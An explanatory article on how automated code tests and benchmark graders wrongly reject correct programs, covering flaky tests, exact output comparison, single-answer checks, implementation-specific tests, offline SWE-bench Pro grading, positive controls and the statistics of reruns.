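# When tests reject correct code: flaky tests, exact comparison, single-answer checks and tests tied to one implementation

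## How a correct program can fail its tests

An automated test is code that runs a program and checks the result. The simplest kind gives the program an input and compares its output with a stored answer. A unit test, the kind most software projects keep next to their code, calls one function and checks what it returns. Programming contests use tests to decide who has solved a problem. Tests are also used to score AI coding models in benchmarks and in a common method of training them. Usually nobody reads the program, and it counts as correct if the tests pass.

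A program is correct if it does what the task description asks. The description "Return these numbers in ascending order" applies to every possible list and leaves the method open, but the tests cover only a handful of lists. A test suite may therefore check too little and pass a program that breaks on an untried input. It may also fail a correct program by checking something the description never mentions, such as whether the function leaves the original list untouched.

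| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | right verdict | false rejection |
| Program is wrong | false acceptance | right verdict |

The research literature treats a pass as the "positive" result, so it calls a false rejection a false negative and a false acceptance a false positive. Each error has a rate:

```
false-rejection rate  = P(fail | correct) = correct programs that fail / all correct programs
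false-acceptance rate = P(pass | wrong)   = wrong programs that pass / all wrong programs
```

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, treats a whole test suite as a classifier and reports the share of known-correct programs that pass, which is one minus the false-rejection rate. That rate can be calculated only when the sample includes correct programs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested reward-checking software with three families of cases, two of which contained no correct candidates. Those two families could reveal only false acceptances, so their false-rejection rate is undefined rather than zero.

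The grader is everything that produces the verdict: the tests, the rule for comparing outputs, the time limits, the container in which the program runs and the script that reads the test log. Nearly all graders for code require a program to pass every test. Adding a test can therefore only turn passes into failures, which may reduce false acceptances but may also increase false rejections. *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, found that every model's score fell as the number of test cases grew, and attributed this to the added tests catching wrong programs. That probably explains most of the drop, but scores would also fall if the added tests rejected correct programs.

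The tests in the CodeContests dataset have both accepted wrong programs and rejected programs listed as correct. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that generated tests and filtering cut the estimated share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. (The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it divides by the programs that passed, whereas the false-acceptance rate above divides by all wrong programs.) *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the dataset's listed correct solutions through its tests. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions, at least one listed solution failed. Some of the generated inputs broke the problem's rules, for example by supplying a zero where the description guaranteed a positive integer, and correct programs can handle such inputs differently.

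Researchers disagree somewhat about which error is more common, accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, while rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They report one exception, "repair tests" written by language models, which were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected even the reference solution supplied with the task. More broadly, they find that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it.

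### Contest problems and repository tasks

A contest problem specifies the input format, the required output, and limits on time and memory. The solver sees a few sample pairs of input and output, and the judge has many more. For some problems, the judge compares each output with the stored one. For others, it runs a checker, a program that decides whether an output is valid for its input. *CodeHacker* (2026) calls the first method a traditional judge and the second a special judge, and its experiments use 1,000 problems of each kind.

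Repository tasks ask for a change to an existing piece of software. Most are modelled on SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that edited the project's test files. Then they ran each pull request's tests before and after applying its code, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

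The two runs sort the tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in, so they are used to check whether the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests pass in both runs and are used to check that a fix doesn't break something else. The solver receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but never sees either group of tests. The developer's own fix is the reference solution, or "gold patch".

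This recipe yields realistic tasks with little effort, but the tests come from people who already had one particular solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests in a pull request exist to validate that specific change and were never meant as a standard for every possible solution. Such tests can both reject correct code and accept incorrect code. *AuraForge* (2026), which examined tests for security fixes, traced several kinds of wrong verdict to tests modelled on a single example. A test modelled on the reference fix fails other correct fixes, and a test modelled on the one published attack passes a fix that blocks only that attack.

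### One grading run

SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* divides grading into preparing the container, applying the patch, running the tests, grading and reporting. In more detail, a run goes like this:

1. The harness starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the project's old code and the libraries it needs.
2. It applies the solver's patch, a file listing which lines to change. A patch that does not apply scores zero.
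3. It runs the tests. Each one compares what the code did with what the test's author expected, and the results go into a text log.
4. A parser reads the log and produces a list of test names, each with a status such as passed, failed or skipped.
5. The grading script looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in that list. If all of them pass, the task counts as resolved.

A correct patch can come to grief at nearly every step. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists unreliable environments among the benchmark's original faults, since a badly prepared container makes tests fail whatever the solver wrote. The log matters too. As Jimenez and colleagues define the rule, a test that is missing from the parsed log counts as failed, so a line that the parser cannot read has the same effect as a bug. The code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* discards every result in a log that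 contains a timeout marker, including tests that had already passed. (There are exceptions in the lenient direction. A skipped pass-to-pass test does no harm, and for a short list of JavaScript projects a missing test counts as a success.)

Small risks also add up when a patch must pass every test. An average SWE-bench task has about 121 tests. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing by accident, independently of the others, a correct patch would fail about 11% of the time.

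### The causes in miniature

Some rejections come and go. A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code without any change to it. Suppose the task is to return a set of colours, in any order:

```
program:  return list({"red", "blue"})     # Python may order these differently on each run
test:     assert result == ["red", "blue"]
```

*Large Language Monkeys* reports this case in two tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The reference solutions happened to sort the items, so they passed every time, while some of the models' solutions passed or failed by chance. In 11.3% of the subset's tasks, the test suite gave inconsistent results on the same candidate solution.

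Time limits produce a similar effect when a program runs close to the line:

```
running time:  1.9 s on an idle machine, 2.1 s on a busy one
limit:         2.0 s
```

Noise this large is common. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which measurement noise alone made identical code appear to run 1.91 times faster.

Decimal numbers cause trouble on every run. Computers store most decimals approximately, so two valid ways of computing a value can differ in the last digits:

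```
program prints:  0.30000000000000004     # the result of 0.1 + 0.2
stored answer:   0.3
```

An exact comparison rejects the first line. The usual remedy is a tolerance, the largest difference that the comparison still treats as equality.

Then there are problems with more than one right answer. Take "print any two numbers from the list 1, 4, 6, 9 that add up to 10":

```
program prints:  4 6
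stored answer:   1 9
```

A traditional judge fails this program, even though a checker that added the two numbers would accept it. *Large Language Monkeys* gives this as the other reason listed solutions failed in CodeContests.

The last cause is the over-specific test, which requires a detail of one implementation that the description neither states nor implies. A function name is the plainest example:

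```
program:  def annotation_of(node): ...
test:     from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation     # ImportError
```

The second line comes from a real task described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The solver has to make Python's type hints appear in generated diagrams, but the issue doesn't include the name `get_annotation`. A solver who picks another name, or needs no new function, fails before any test in the file runs. Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated this problem and removed tasks whose logs showed errors typical of missing names, because even human developers could not guess an arbitrary name. This task passed both that filter and the later human screening that produced SWE-bench Verified.

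### When the verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the grader's verdicts to train the model. The model writes several programs, called rollouts, for each task. The grader runs each one against tests the model cannot see and assigns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then makes rewarded attempts more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. GRPO, a popular choice, does this by scoring each rollout against the average of the others on the same task. The method is cheap because no human judges the programs, but this also means that a correct program the grader rejects gets the same 0 as one that crashes. Ray stresses that the reward is itself software that parses, compares and enforces timeouts, and that any of these parts can have bugs.

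### Why the error escapes notice

A false acceptance has a fair chance of being discovered, because someone may eventually use the program and see it break. A false rejection is harder to notice because it looks like any other failed attempt, and a hard benchmark is expected to produce those. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes how the SWE-bench protocol groups partial fixes, patches that break other features and attempts that never yielded a valid patch together as unsuccessful. A correct patch that fails one bad test is counted the same way. An ordinary benchmark run has no step for appealing the result, as a human contestant might.

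Wrongly rejected programs are harder to notice when the model being tested is weak, because they make up a smaller share of the failures. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct programs and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If a weak model submits 1,000 programs and 200 are correct, the grader rejects 20 correct programs and 760 wrong ones. A person reading failures at random would find about one mistaken rejection in every 39. If a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 right, the same grader rejects 90 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, so almost half the failures are the grader's mistakes.

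A similar problem affected CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks AI agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its creators ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a statistical interval around their results. When the three runs agreed exactly, the interval had zero width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, such edge cases were much less apparent when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%. They were noticed after an agent reached 78% and the researcher Nicholas Carlini examined the grading. The creators manually regraded eight tasks as correct and dropped a ninth that nobody could reproduce any more, which raised the score to 95%.

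Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a task is more likely broken than too hard when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts. This rule misses tests that reject one valid approach but accept another, because the model then sometimes passes and the task merely looks difficult. For those cases, Anthropic recommends reading the transcripts, the full records of what the model did, to see whether the model made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

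## Measuring how often a grader rejects correct code

Benchmark builders usually check a new grader by running the reference solution through it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends an automatic solver because it helps show that a task is configured correctly. If the reference solution fails, something is wrong with the task or its environment. If it passes, the tests accept at least one correct program, but it is the one their author had in mind.

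Sometimes the reference solution cannot fail the tests. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a rebuilt version of the CodeContests dataset, produced the expected outputs by running a known solution on each input, so that solution will match them whatever the input is. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which scores test suites written by AI agents, counts a test as valid if one reference program passes it, and runs each suite three times to remove unstable tests. A test that passes only programs sharing some quirk of the reference program would still count as valid.

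Measuring the false-rejection rate takes positive controls, which are programs known to be correct by other means, and they need to differ from the reference solution. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Collect correct programs that solve the task in different ways, and record the reason for believing that each one is correct.
2. Run each of them several times through the complete grader, with the same container, time limits and log parser that a real submission would meet.
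3. Run an empty submission and some known-wrong programs too, since a grader that accepts everything would otherwise look perfect.
4. When a control fails, have people decide from the task description whether the test, the control or the description is at fault.
5. Divide the wrongly rejected controls by all the controls, for each task as well as overall, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.

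Papers often report the share of controls that pass, rather than the share rejected. *AetherCode* calls this the "true positive rate", *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) calls it "recall", and other work calls it "fidelity".

### Finding controls

Contest problems have plenty of controls, because thousands of people have submitted solutions and the contest platform has judged them. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem from CodeContests, then ran all 1.72 million submissions, covering 10,166 problems, through the dataset's tests. On more than 4,000 of those problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions but passed at most 10% of the correct ones, a fault that checking only incorrect submissions would have missed.

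They traced this mainly to inputs that broke the problem's rules and to missing checkers, the same two faults that *Large Language Monkeys* had found in the dataset. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed a validity check.

False rejections are harder to measure on repository tasks, since usually only one developer has fixed a given issue. Patches from AI models are the obvious substitute for more human fixes, preferably from several models, because one model's patches may all take a similar approach. Evaluators can also rewrite the reference solution without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming an internal helper function or moving it to another file. These rewrites take little work and are about as likely to be correct as the original. They can expose a test that depends on an internal name, but they won't reveal a test that rejects a different valid approach,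 because they are based on the same interpretation of the task as the original.

### Establishing that a control is correct

The evidence that a control is correct has to come from somewhere other than the tests being measured. If someone collects patches that passed a benchmark's tests and runs the same tests on them again, the rejection rate will be zero, apart from flaky tests, however bad the tests are. Any correct patch that the tests reject would never have entered the sample.

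For contest problems, a program is labelled correct if it passes the platform's hidden tests. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* that this is good evidence but not proof. A platform's tests can miss bugs too, so a new test that rejects an "accepted" program may be right. Researchers therefore interpret a low pass rate among accepted programs differently. Wang and colleagues treat it mainly as a sign of flawed tests, while *CodeHacker*, which generates tests designed to break accepted programs, treats it as a sign that the programs were wrong. The pass rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

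Liang and colleagues offer some evidence on which is more likely. They had language models write test inputs for contest problems, used one accepted program to supply the expected outputs, and measured the share of faulty submissions the tests caught. Mutating the inputs seemed to raise that share by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. The gain shrank to about 4 points when they kept only the tests on which a second accepted program gave the same output, and to between 1.1 and 2.4 points when three programs had to agree. Most of the apparent improvement had come from tests that would also have failed an accepted program.

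They then gave two doctoral students in software engineering 300 inputs on which the accepted programs disagreed or failed to finish. The students saw the problem statement, the public examples and the input, but not how any program had behaved. The study's weighted estimate is that both students would judge 94.4% of such inputs invalid and 3.6% valid. So a disagreement among accepted programs usually meant the test was bad, at least in this sample, where mutation had produced most of the inputs. The estimated valid share was much higher, at 27.9%, among inputs from fresh model calls, though only 50 of the sampled inputs were of this kind.

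For settling individual cases, Liang and colleagues suggest several methods:

- a program that checks the input against the stated rules
- a slow but simple solver that tries every possibility on small inputs
- a rerun with looser time and memory limits
- independent human review

Looser limits restored agreement in three of the 18 cases that both students had called valid. The first two methods are rarely available for repository tasks, so audits of those benchmarks rely on expert annotators to read the issue and the patch. If the description is ambiguous, it seems best to report the rate twice, once counting the case as a false rejection and once leaving it out.

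### How many controls are enough

Suppose every control passes. The true false-rejection rate could still be above zero, since a small sample may simply have missed the rejections. If the true rate is *p* and the controls are independent, the chance that none of *n* controls is rejected is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
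p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Independent controls, none rejected | 95% upper limit on the false-rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 99 | 2.98% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The top row shows the usual check with a reference solution. Even if the reference were drawn at random from all correct programs, a pass would rule out only rejection rates above 95%. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of controls gives nearly the same limit as the table.

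The formula needs independent controls, so running one patch three times does not count as three controls. Repeated runs help catch flaky tests, but not reliably, because a control that fails one run in ten will still pass three runs in a row 73% of the time. Several patches for the same task aren't fully independent either, because they are all run against the same tests, and a single bad test may reject them all. A cautious auditor therefore also calculates the limit by counting tasks instead of patches.

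An overall average can also mislead. A false-rejection rate of 10% might mean that every task rejects one correct program in ten, or that a tenth of the tasks reject every correct program. These problems need different fixes, so the per-task rates are worth keeping.

### Offline grading of SWE-bench Pro

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) shows how quickly a large sample can shrink. The first of its two studies used SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, to examine whether cutting the grader off from the internet makes it reject patches it used to accept. The second reran the archive of a self-improving agent.

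There are good reasons to cut off internet access. An agent may use it to download the official fix, and tests that fetch software libraries while they run can break when an outside server changes. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, therefore puts the libraries that the tests need into each task's container image. But a correct patch may fail if it needs a library version that isn't in the image.

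Ding and colleagues fixed their hypothesis, code and sample before collecting the main data. The hypothesis was that SWE-bench Pro's offline option rejects at least 3% of accepted patches, and they predicted that the data would not support it. They drew 120 tasks and took up to four accepted patches for each from published agent runs. Every patch went through three set-ups, three times each:

- **Baseline:** an offline container with a local copy of whatever Go libraries the patch requested, to imitate the normal grader with internet access. (Go is a programming language, and some of the benchmark's Go tasks download libraries during testing.)
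- **Restricted:** the offline option as supplied, with nothing added.
- **Restored:** the offline container plus the patch's own libraries, except later versions of the project under repair, which might contain the fix.

A patch counted as a confirmed loss only if it passed all three baseline runs, failed all three restricted runs with a network error in the logs, and passed all three restored runs. This design separates the effect of the missing libraries from most other causes of failure. The study also excluded any task unless its reference patch passed every restricted run and an empty patch failed every one.

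Of 312 patches drawn, 281 could be evaluated, and none of them lost its verdict. Only 59 of these, on 25 Go tasks, were run under different set-ups. The other 222, written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, ran under identical conditions every time, so they provide no evidence about the effect of missing libraries. It would therefore be a mistake to put all 281 into the formula, which would give an upper limit of 1.06%.

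With zero rejections in 59 patches, the upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95%, which doesn't rule out the 3% rate the study was designed to test. The limit is 11.29% when counted by task, with zero rejections in 25. Another 13 Go patches were drawn but could not be evaluated, and if all of them were rejections, the limit for patches would be 27.17%. Ding and colleagues say the result gives no assurance of safety. They add that even if all 91 Go tasks available for sampling had been eligible and free of rejections, the limit by task would have been 3.24%, still above 3%. An auditor should therefore count the cases a change can affect before starting, and sample those directly.

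The study also doesn't measure how often the official tests wrongly reject correct patches. Every patch in the sample had already passed those tests, so the study could detect only the additional rejections caused by going offline. There is slight reason to check the official failures, because nine of the 112 officially failed patches included as negative controls passed every run in every set-up. Nobody has established why, and some of those nine may be wrong in ways that the tests miss.

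A follow-up on the remaining 63 Go tasks was inconclusive. Two patches each failed one restricted run, but the reference patch for one of those tasks had crashed in the same way during a baseline run, so the missing libraries may not have been the cause.

### A cache that suited the reference solution

The same paper reports a much clearer case of false rejection in a preliminary stage that used separate tasks. Ding and colleagues deliberately picked 11 Go tasks whose reference patch changes the project's list of required libraries. On eight of them, the reference patch itself failed under the plain offline option.

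A natural repair is to find the libraries the reference solution needs and cache them inside the container. Du and colleagues' software includes a tool that does this, but according to its documentation, a correct fix that needs a different version of a library cannot download it. When Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a cache and reran the reference patches, they now passed on all 11 tasks, so the grader would have passed the usual check.

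Then they tried 15 other accepted patches, spread over seven of the tasks. Six failed all three runs with the cache, and all six passed every run once their own libraries were added. The six came from four models and were for three of the tasks. On one of these tasks, from the Flipt project, patches from three models had each added a version of the `semver` library that the reference solution didn't use. The container couldn't supply it, so the patches failed for a reason unrelated to their behaviour.

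The rejection rate of six out of 15, or 40%, is not an estimate of how often such caches reject good patches, because the researchers chose tasks where trouble was likely. In the follow-up, four more tasks had reference patches that changed library versions, and none of their nine evaluable patches failed under the cache. The six cases do show that a grader can pass its reference solution on every task and still repeatedly reject accepted alternatives for a known reason. Finding them took computing time but no new labels, because other people's accepted patches were already public. All six passed when run with their own libraries, but the study did not establish that wrong patches would still fail under this fix.

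### Filtering tests with human submissions

Researchers can also use controls to repair a test suite. Chambon and colleagues, at Meta and the French research institute Inria, did this in July 2026 when they built DMC-Optim, a dataset for training models to write fast programs. They started from CodeContests and, to make the tests stricter, had a language model write programs that generate new inputs. They took the expected outputs from human submissions, and kept a batch of 15 inputs only if at least two verified human solutions produced identical outputs on all of them.

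The dataset shrank considerably on the way:

| Step | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 12,275 |
| Remove overlaps with evaluation benchmarks and faulty descriptions | 11,468 |
| Require both correct and incorrect solutions in Python | 6,706 |
| Rerun the solutions on the original tests | 3,928 |
| Add new correctness tests and filter | 3,061 |
| Keep problems that survive every filtering pass | 2,978 |
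| Require both new correctness tests and new speed tests | 2,723 |

The biggest loss, 4,762 problems, came from a lack of controls rather than from bad tests. Filtering on the new correctness tests removed 867.

Before setting the filters, Chambon and colleagues measured the effect of the unfiltered tests on a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which had received new tests. On average, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. There was no change for 121 problems, while 20 lost more than half of their correct programs.

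A closer look at 50 problems turned up quite different reasons for the losses:

| Problem | Correct programs passing, before → after | Wrong programs passing, before → after | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| train/67 | 100% → 11.8% | 5.3% → 0% | inputs too slow for most correct programs |
| train/88 | 100% → 18.2% | 2.0% → 0% | tests still too aggressive after filtering |
| train/97 | 100% → 48.0% | 27.6% → 0% | an input broke the specification |
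| train/86 | 100% → 48.2% | 6.7% → 0.1% | some inputs invalid or ambiguous |
| train/20 | 100% → 92.7% | 0% → 0% | valid tests found real bugs in "correct" programs |
| train/103 | 100% → 98.3% | 32.9% → 0% | valid tests caught 26 wrong programs and three mislabelled ones |

Only two of the 17 correct programs for train/67 pass its new tests. Checking only wrong programs would miss this, and the new tests for both train/67 and train/97 would look successful because they reject every wrong program. But discarding every test that a correct program fails would have removed the good tests in train/20 and train/103. Chambon and colleagues give three possible reasons for a control to fail: the test is invalid, the control has a bug that earlier tests missed, or the problem allows several answers and exact comparison does not suit it.

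Their filters are an attempt to tell these apart at scale. For the correctness tests, they work at three levels:

- **Tests:** remove a new test if more than 20% of the correct programs time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a wrong output. Caps limit how many tests a problem can lose this way.
- **Programs:** drop a "correct" program from the controls if it still fails the tests that remain.
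- **Problems:** drop the whole problem if it has lost more than 25% of its correct programs, if fewer than five are left, or if more than 5% of the wrong programs still pass.

The reasoning is that a single program that fails a test probably has a bug, whereas a large group failing the same test suggests that the test is wrong. This is sensible but not certain, because many contestants can make the same mistake. Chambon and colleagues acknowledge this and discard problems where the evidence is too mixed. They also warn that strict filtering may favour easy problems, since tests and programs disagree most on hard ones.

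A fair estimate of the error rate after filtering needs correct programs that played no part in the filtering. The researchers had already removed every "correct" program that failed the original tests, so the 99.99% starting figure doesn't show that those tests almost never rejected correct code. The same selection happens at the end, because a program remains a control only if it passes the filtered suite. Liang and colleagues recommend fixing the test suite first, then running it on at least two independent accepted programs. With 200 accepted submissions for a problem, an auditor could use 100 to filter the tests and the other 100 to measure how often the filtered tests still reject correct code.

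## Unstable runs and time limits

If a positive control passes one run and fails the next, the test may be flaky, the control may have an intermittent bug, or the machine may have been busy during the failed run. A failed verdict looks the same in all three cases, so it helps to know how flakiness usually arises.

### Common mechanisms

Some tests depend on the order in which they run. One test changes something that outlasts it, such as a global variable, a file or a database row, and a later test fails because of the change:

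```
cache = {}

def test_add():
    cache["user"] = "Ana"
    assert len(cache) == 1

def test_starts_empty():
    assert cache == {}           # fails if test_add ran earlier
```

In the terminology of *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021), `test_starts_empty` is a victim and `test_add` is a polluter. Conversely, a "brittle" test passes only if an earlier test has set something up, so it fails when run alone. A grader that always runs the same tests in the same order hides both problems. They can reappear when it runs only some of the tests, splits them across processors or includes extra tests the solver wrote. Giving every test its own fresh state fixes both problems.

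Other tests don't wait long enough for work in the background. Gruber and colleagues found one in a library for the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. In simplified form:

```
button.press()
time.sleep(0.01)
assert handler.called            # fails if the handler needs 0.02 s
```

A longer pause makes the failure rarer but slows every run. Waiting for the event itself, up to a generous maximum, is better because the test can continue as soon as the event occurs, while slow programs still have time to pass.

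Randomness causes trouble when a test assumes that an unlikely result will never come up. One test in the same study shuffled a deck of cards and checked that the top card had changed:

```
top = deck.top
deck.shuffle()
assert deck.top != top           # a fair shuffle of 52 cards fails 1 time in 52
```

Fixing the seed, the number from which a random generator starts, is the usual way to make every run give the same result, but in a grader it can turn an occasional false rejection into a permanent one. For example, if a test expects shuffling to move the top card, a correct method may leave that card in place under the chosen seed and fail every time. A test that stores the exact order produced by the reference solution will reject nearly every other method. It is safer to check that the deck still holds the same cards and that several shuffles don't all come out alike.

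The same trap exists with unordered collections. Since version 3.3, Python has by default varied the internal order of its sets from one run to the next, and file systems may list files in any order they like:

```
assert archive.member_names == ["a.txt", "b.txt"]      # b.txt may come first
```

A builder can force Python to use the same order on every run, but then a correct program that produces a different order will always fail. If the description leaves the order open, the test should sort both lists before comparing them.

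Clocks produce failures that are hard to reproduce. A scheduling library had a test that created a job to run every five minutes and checked that the next run was at least a second away:

```
job = schedule(every="5 minutes")
assert job.next_run - now() >= one_second      # fails in the last second before a run
```

This fails about once in 300 attempts. A hard-coded date is worse, since a test that expects a certificate to be valid "today" passes until the certificate expires and then fails for everyone. Test authors often substitute a fake clock, which should apply to the whole container because a correct program may read the time through a different function from the one the test replaced.

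Network access makes the verdict depend on somebody else's server. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a library that looks up addresses online, whose test failed when the service took more than ten seconds to reply:

```
result = geocoder.komoot(address, timeout=10)
assert result.ok                 # fails if the service is slow or offline
```

A stored copy of the reply, served from inside the container, removes the dependence.

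Finally, a library may change between one build of the container and the next:

```
pip install somelib              # whichever version is newest today
pip install somelib==2.4.1       # the same version next year
```

Rerunning the tests in one container won't reveal this, because every run uses the same version. Ding and colleagues saw the effect when they repeated part of their work with rebuilt containers for SWE-bench Verified. Eight patches for Astropy, an astronomy library, failed every run in the old containers and passed every run in the new ones. The old containers used version 7.4.0 of the test runner pytest and the new ones used 7.1.2, but the researchers did not establish that this difference was the cause. Pinning a version keeps the verdict stable, but the verdict can stay wrong if that version is faulty.

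### How common flaky tests are

Luo and colleagues carried out one of the first studies of flaky tests in 2014. According to Gruber and colleagues, Luo's team collected 201 code changes that seemed to fix flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, checked them by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories. This showed which kinds of flakiness developers had noticed and repaired, but not how many flaky tests there were.

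Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the switches from passing to failing involved a flaky test. A later Google post reported that around 63,000 tests, less than 2% of the total, had a flaky run in one week. This share is probably lower partly because the period was short, since a test that fails once in a thousand runs may well not fail in a given week. The later post also reported that larger tests were much more likely to be flaky, which is a problem for repository benchmarks because their tests often load a whole project.

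Gruber and colleagues ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects 400 times each, half in a fixed order and half in random order. They found 7,571 flaky tests among 876,186, or 0.86%. Of these, 59% were flaky because they depended on test order, and 28% because of infrastructure problems, such as a library that failed to install or a full disk. The researchers examined 100 of the remaining tests by hand and found that 42 were flaky because of network access and 37 because of randomness.

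The 0.86% figure is too high for a grader that always uses the same order. The order-dependent tests changed their verdict only when the researchers shuffled them, and without those tests the share is 0.35%. Even so, a task with 121 tests, the SWE-bench average, would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one flaky test if they were spread evenly. (They aren't: only 4.5% of the projects had any.)

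More recent figures vary with the projects chosen. In the dataset used in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026), 280 of 8,574 Java tests, or 3.3%, had given mixed results over 100 runs. The researchers asked three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b, to identify flaky tests from the test code alone. Even the best combination of model and prompt did only slightly better than guessing. Newer models may well do better, but part of the difficulty is missing information. When the researchers read 50 flaky tests themselves, the cause was often in a helper function that the test code didn't show. Running the tests many times is still the surest way to find the flaky ones.

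### The arithmetic of reruns

Suppose a task has forty tests and each one wrongly fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. A correct program has to pass all forty:

```
P(correct program rejected) = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 = 18.2%
```

So the grader rejects nearly one correct program in five, although each test works 199 times out of 200. Finding such tests takes a lot of runs. The formula for positive controls works here too: if a test fails a correct program with probability *f*, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*) runs:

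| How often the test fails a correct program | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gruber and colleagues estimated from their data that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% sure that a typical test has no flakiness from causes other than test order. The three runs that many benchmark builders use have only a 3% chance of catching a test that fails 1% of the time. More runs are practical for most suites, because each run checks every test. For a two-minute suite, 300 runs take ten hours of machine time, and they can run in parallel.

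When a submission fails, the easiest response is to run the tests again and accept any pass. Google has used a version of this, in which a test marked as flaky reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco called it "hardly a perfect solution", because developers then ignore the flakiness. With three runs, it also takes 45 minutes to discover that a 15-minute test is really broken.

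For a grader, the bigger drawback is that a wrong program gets three chances too. Take a program with a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and suppose it passes the suite 30% of the time. The table compares four rules, using the same forty tests as before and running the whole suite each time:

| Rule | Correct program rejected | Program with the race accepted |
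|---|---|---|
| one run | 18.2% | 30% |
| any pass in three runs | 0.6% | 65.7% |
| at least two passes in three | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| three passes in three | 45.2% | 2.7% |

None of these rules is very good, because they treat every failed run alike. A few more runs of the failed test can distinguish a failure that recurs 70% of the time from one that recurs 0.5% of the time. Suppose the grader runs that test ten more times and forgives the failure only if at least nine of the ten pass. A test that wrongly fails 0.5% of the time will fail two or more of the ten about 0.1% of the time, so the share of correct programs rejected drops from 18.2% to roughly 0.02%. The program with the race almost never passes the reruns, but it still passes the first run 30% of the time, and then the grader doesn't rerun the test.

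To reduce that 30%, the grader can run the whole suite three times and check every failure in this way. It would then accept the program with the race 2.7% of the time and reject a correct program about 0.07% of the time. Each correct submission would need, on average, about six extra runs of a single test in addition to the three full runs.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, and infrastructure failures often aren't. Gruber and colleagues found that such failures tend to cluster, with every run on one machine failing within a short period. To identify tests affected by them, the researchers split 200 runs into ten batches, spread across different machines and several hours apart. If a test's verdict changed only between batches, they attributed the flakiness to infrastructure. Ten reruns on a machine that has just failed may all fail, so some should go to another machine.

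Reruns also can't show that an unstable program is wrong. A correct program that returns a set of colours in varying order may fail half its runs because the test accepts only one order. A race condition can produce the same pattern, so somebody has to read the task description to tell the two apart.

### Choosing a remedy

The arithmetic suggests repairing the cause where possible, and using reruns for the rare failures that remain. Which repair to use depends on what fails and when:

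| What repeated runs show | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Known-correct programs sometimes fail, and the cause is randomness inside the test | Seed the test's own inputs, but don't store an expected result that depends on the reference solution's use of the seed |
| Failures depend on test order, the network or the machine | Isolate: fresh state for each test, pinned libraries, local copies of network data |
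| Known-correct programs sometimes fail for an unknown reason | Quarantine: keep running the test and recording its results, but leave it out of the verdict |
| Known-correct programs fail very rarely, say less than once in a hundred runs | Rerun the failed test about ten times, partly on another machine |
| Only one submission is unstable, and known-correct programs never fail the test | Treat it as a possible bug, and read the program and the description |
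| Nobody can repair a quarantined test | Delete it |

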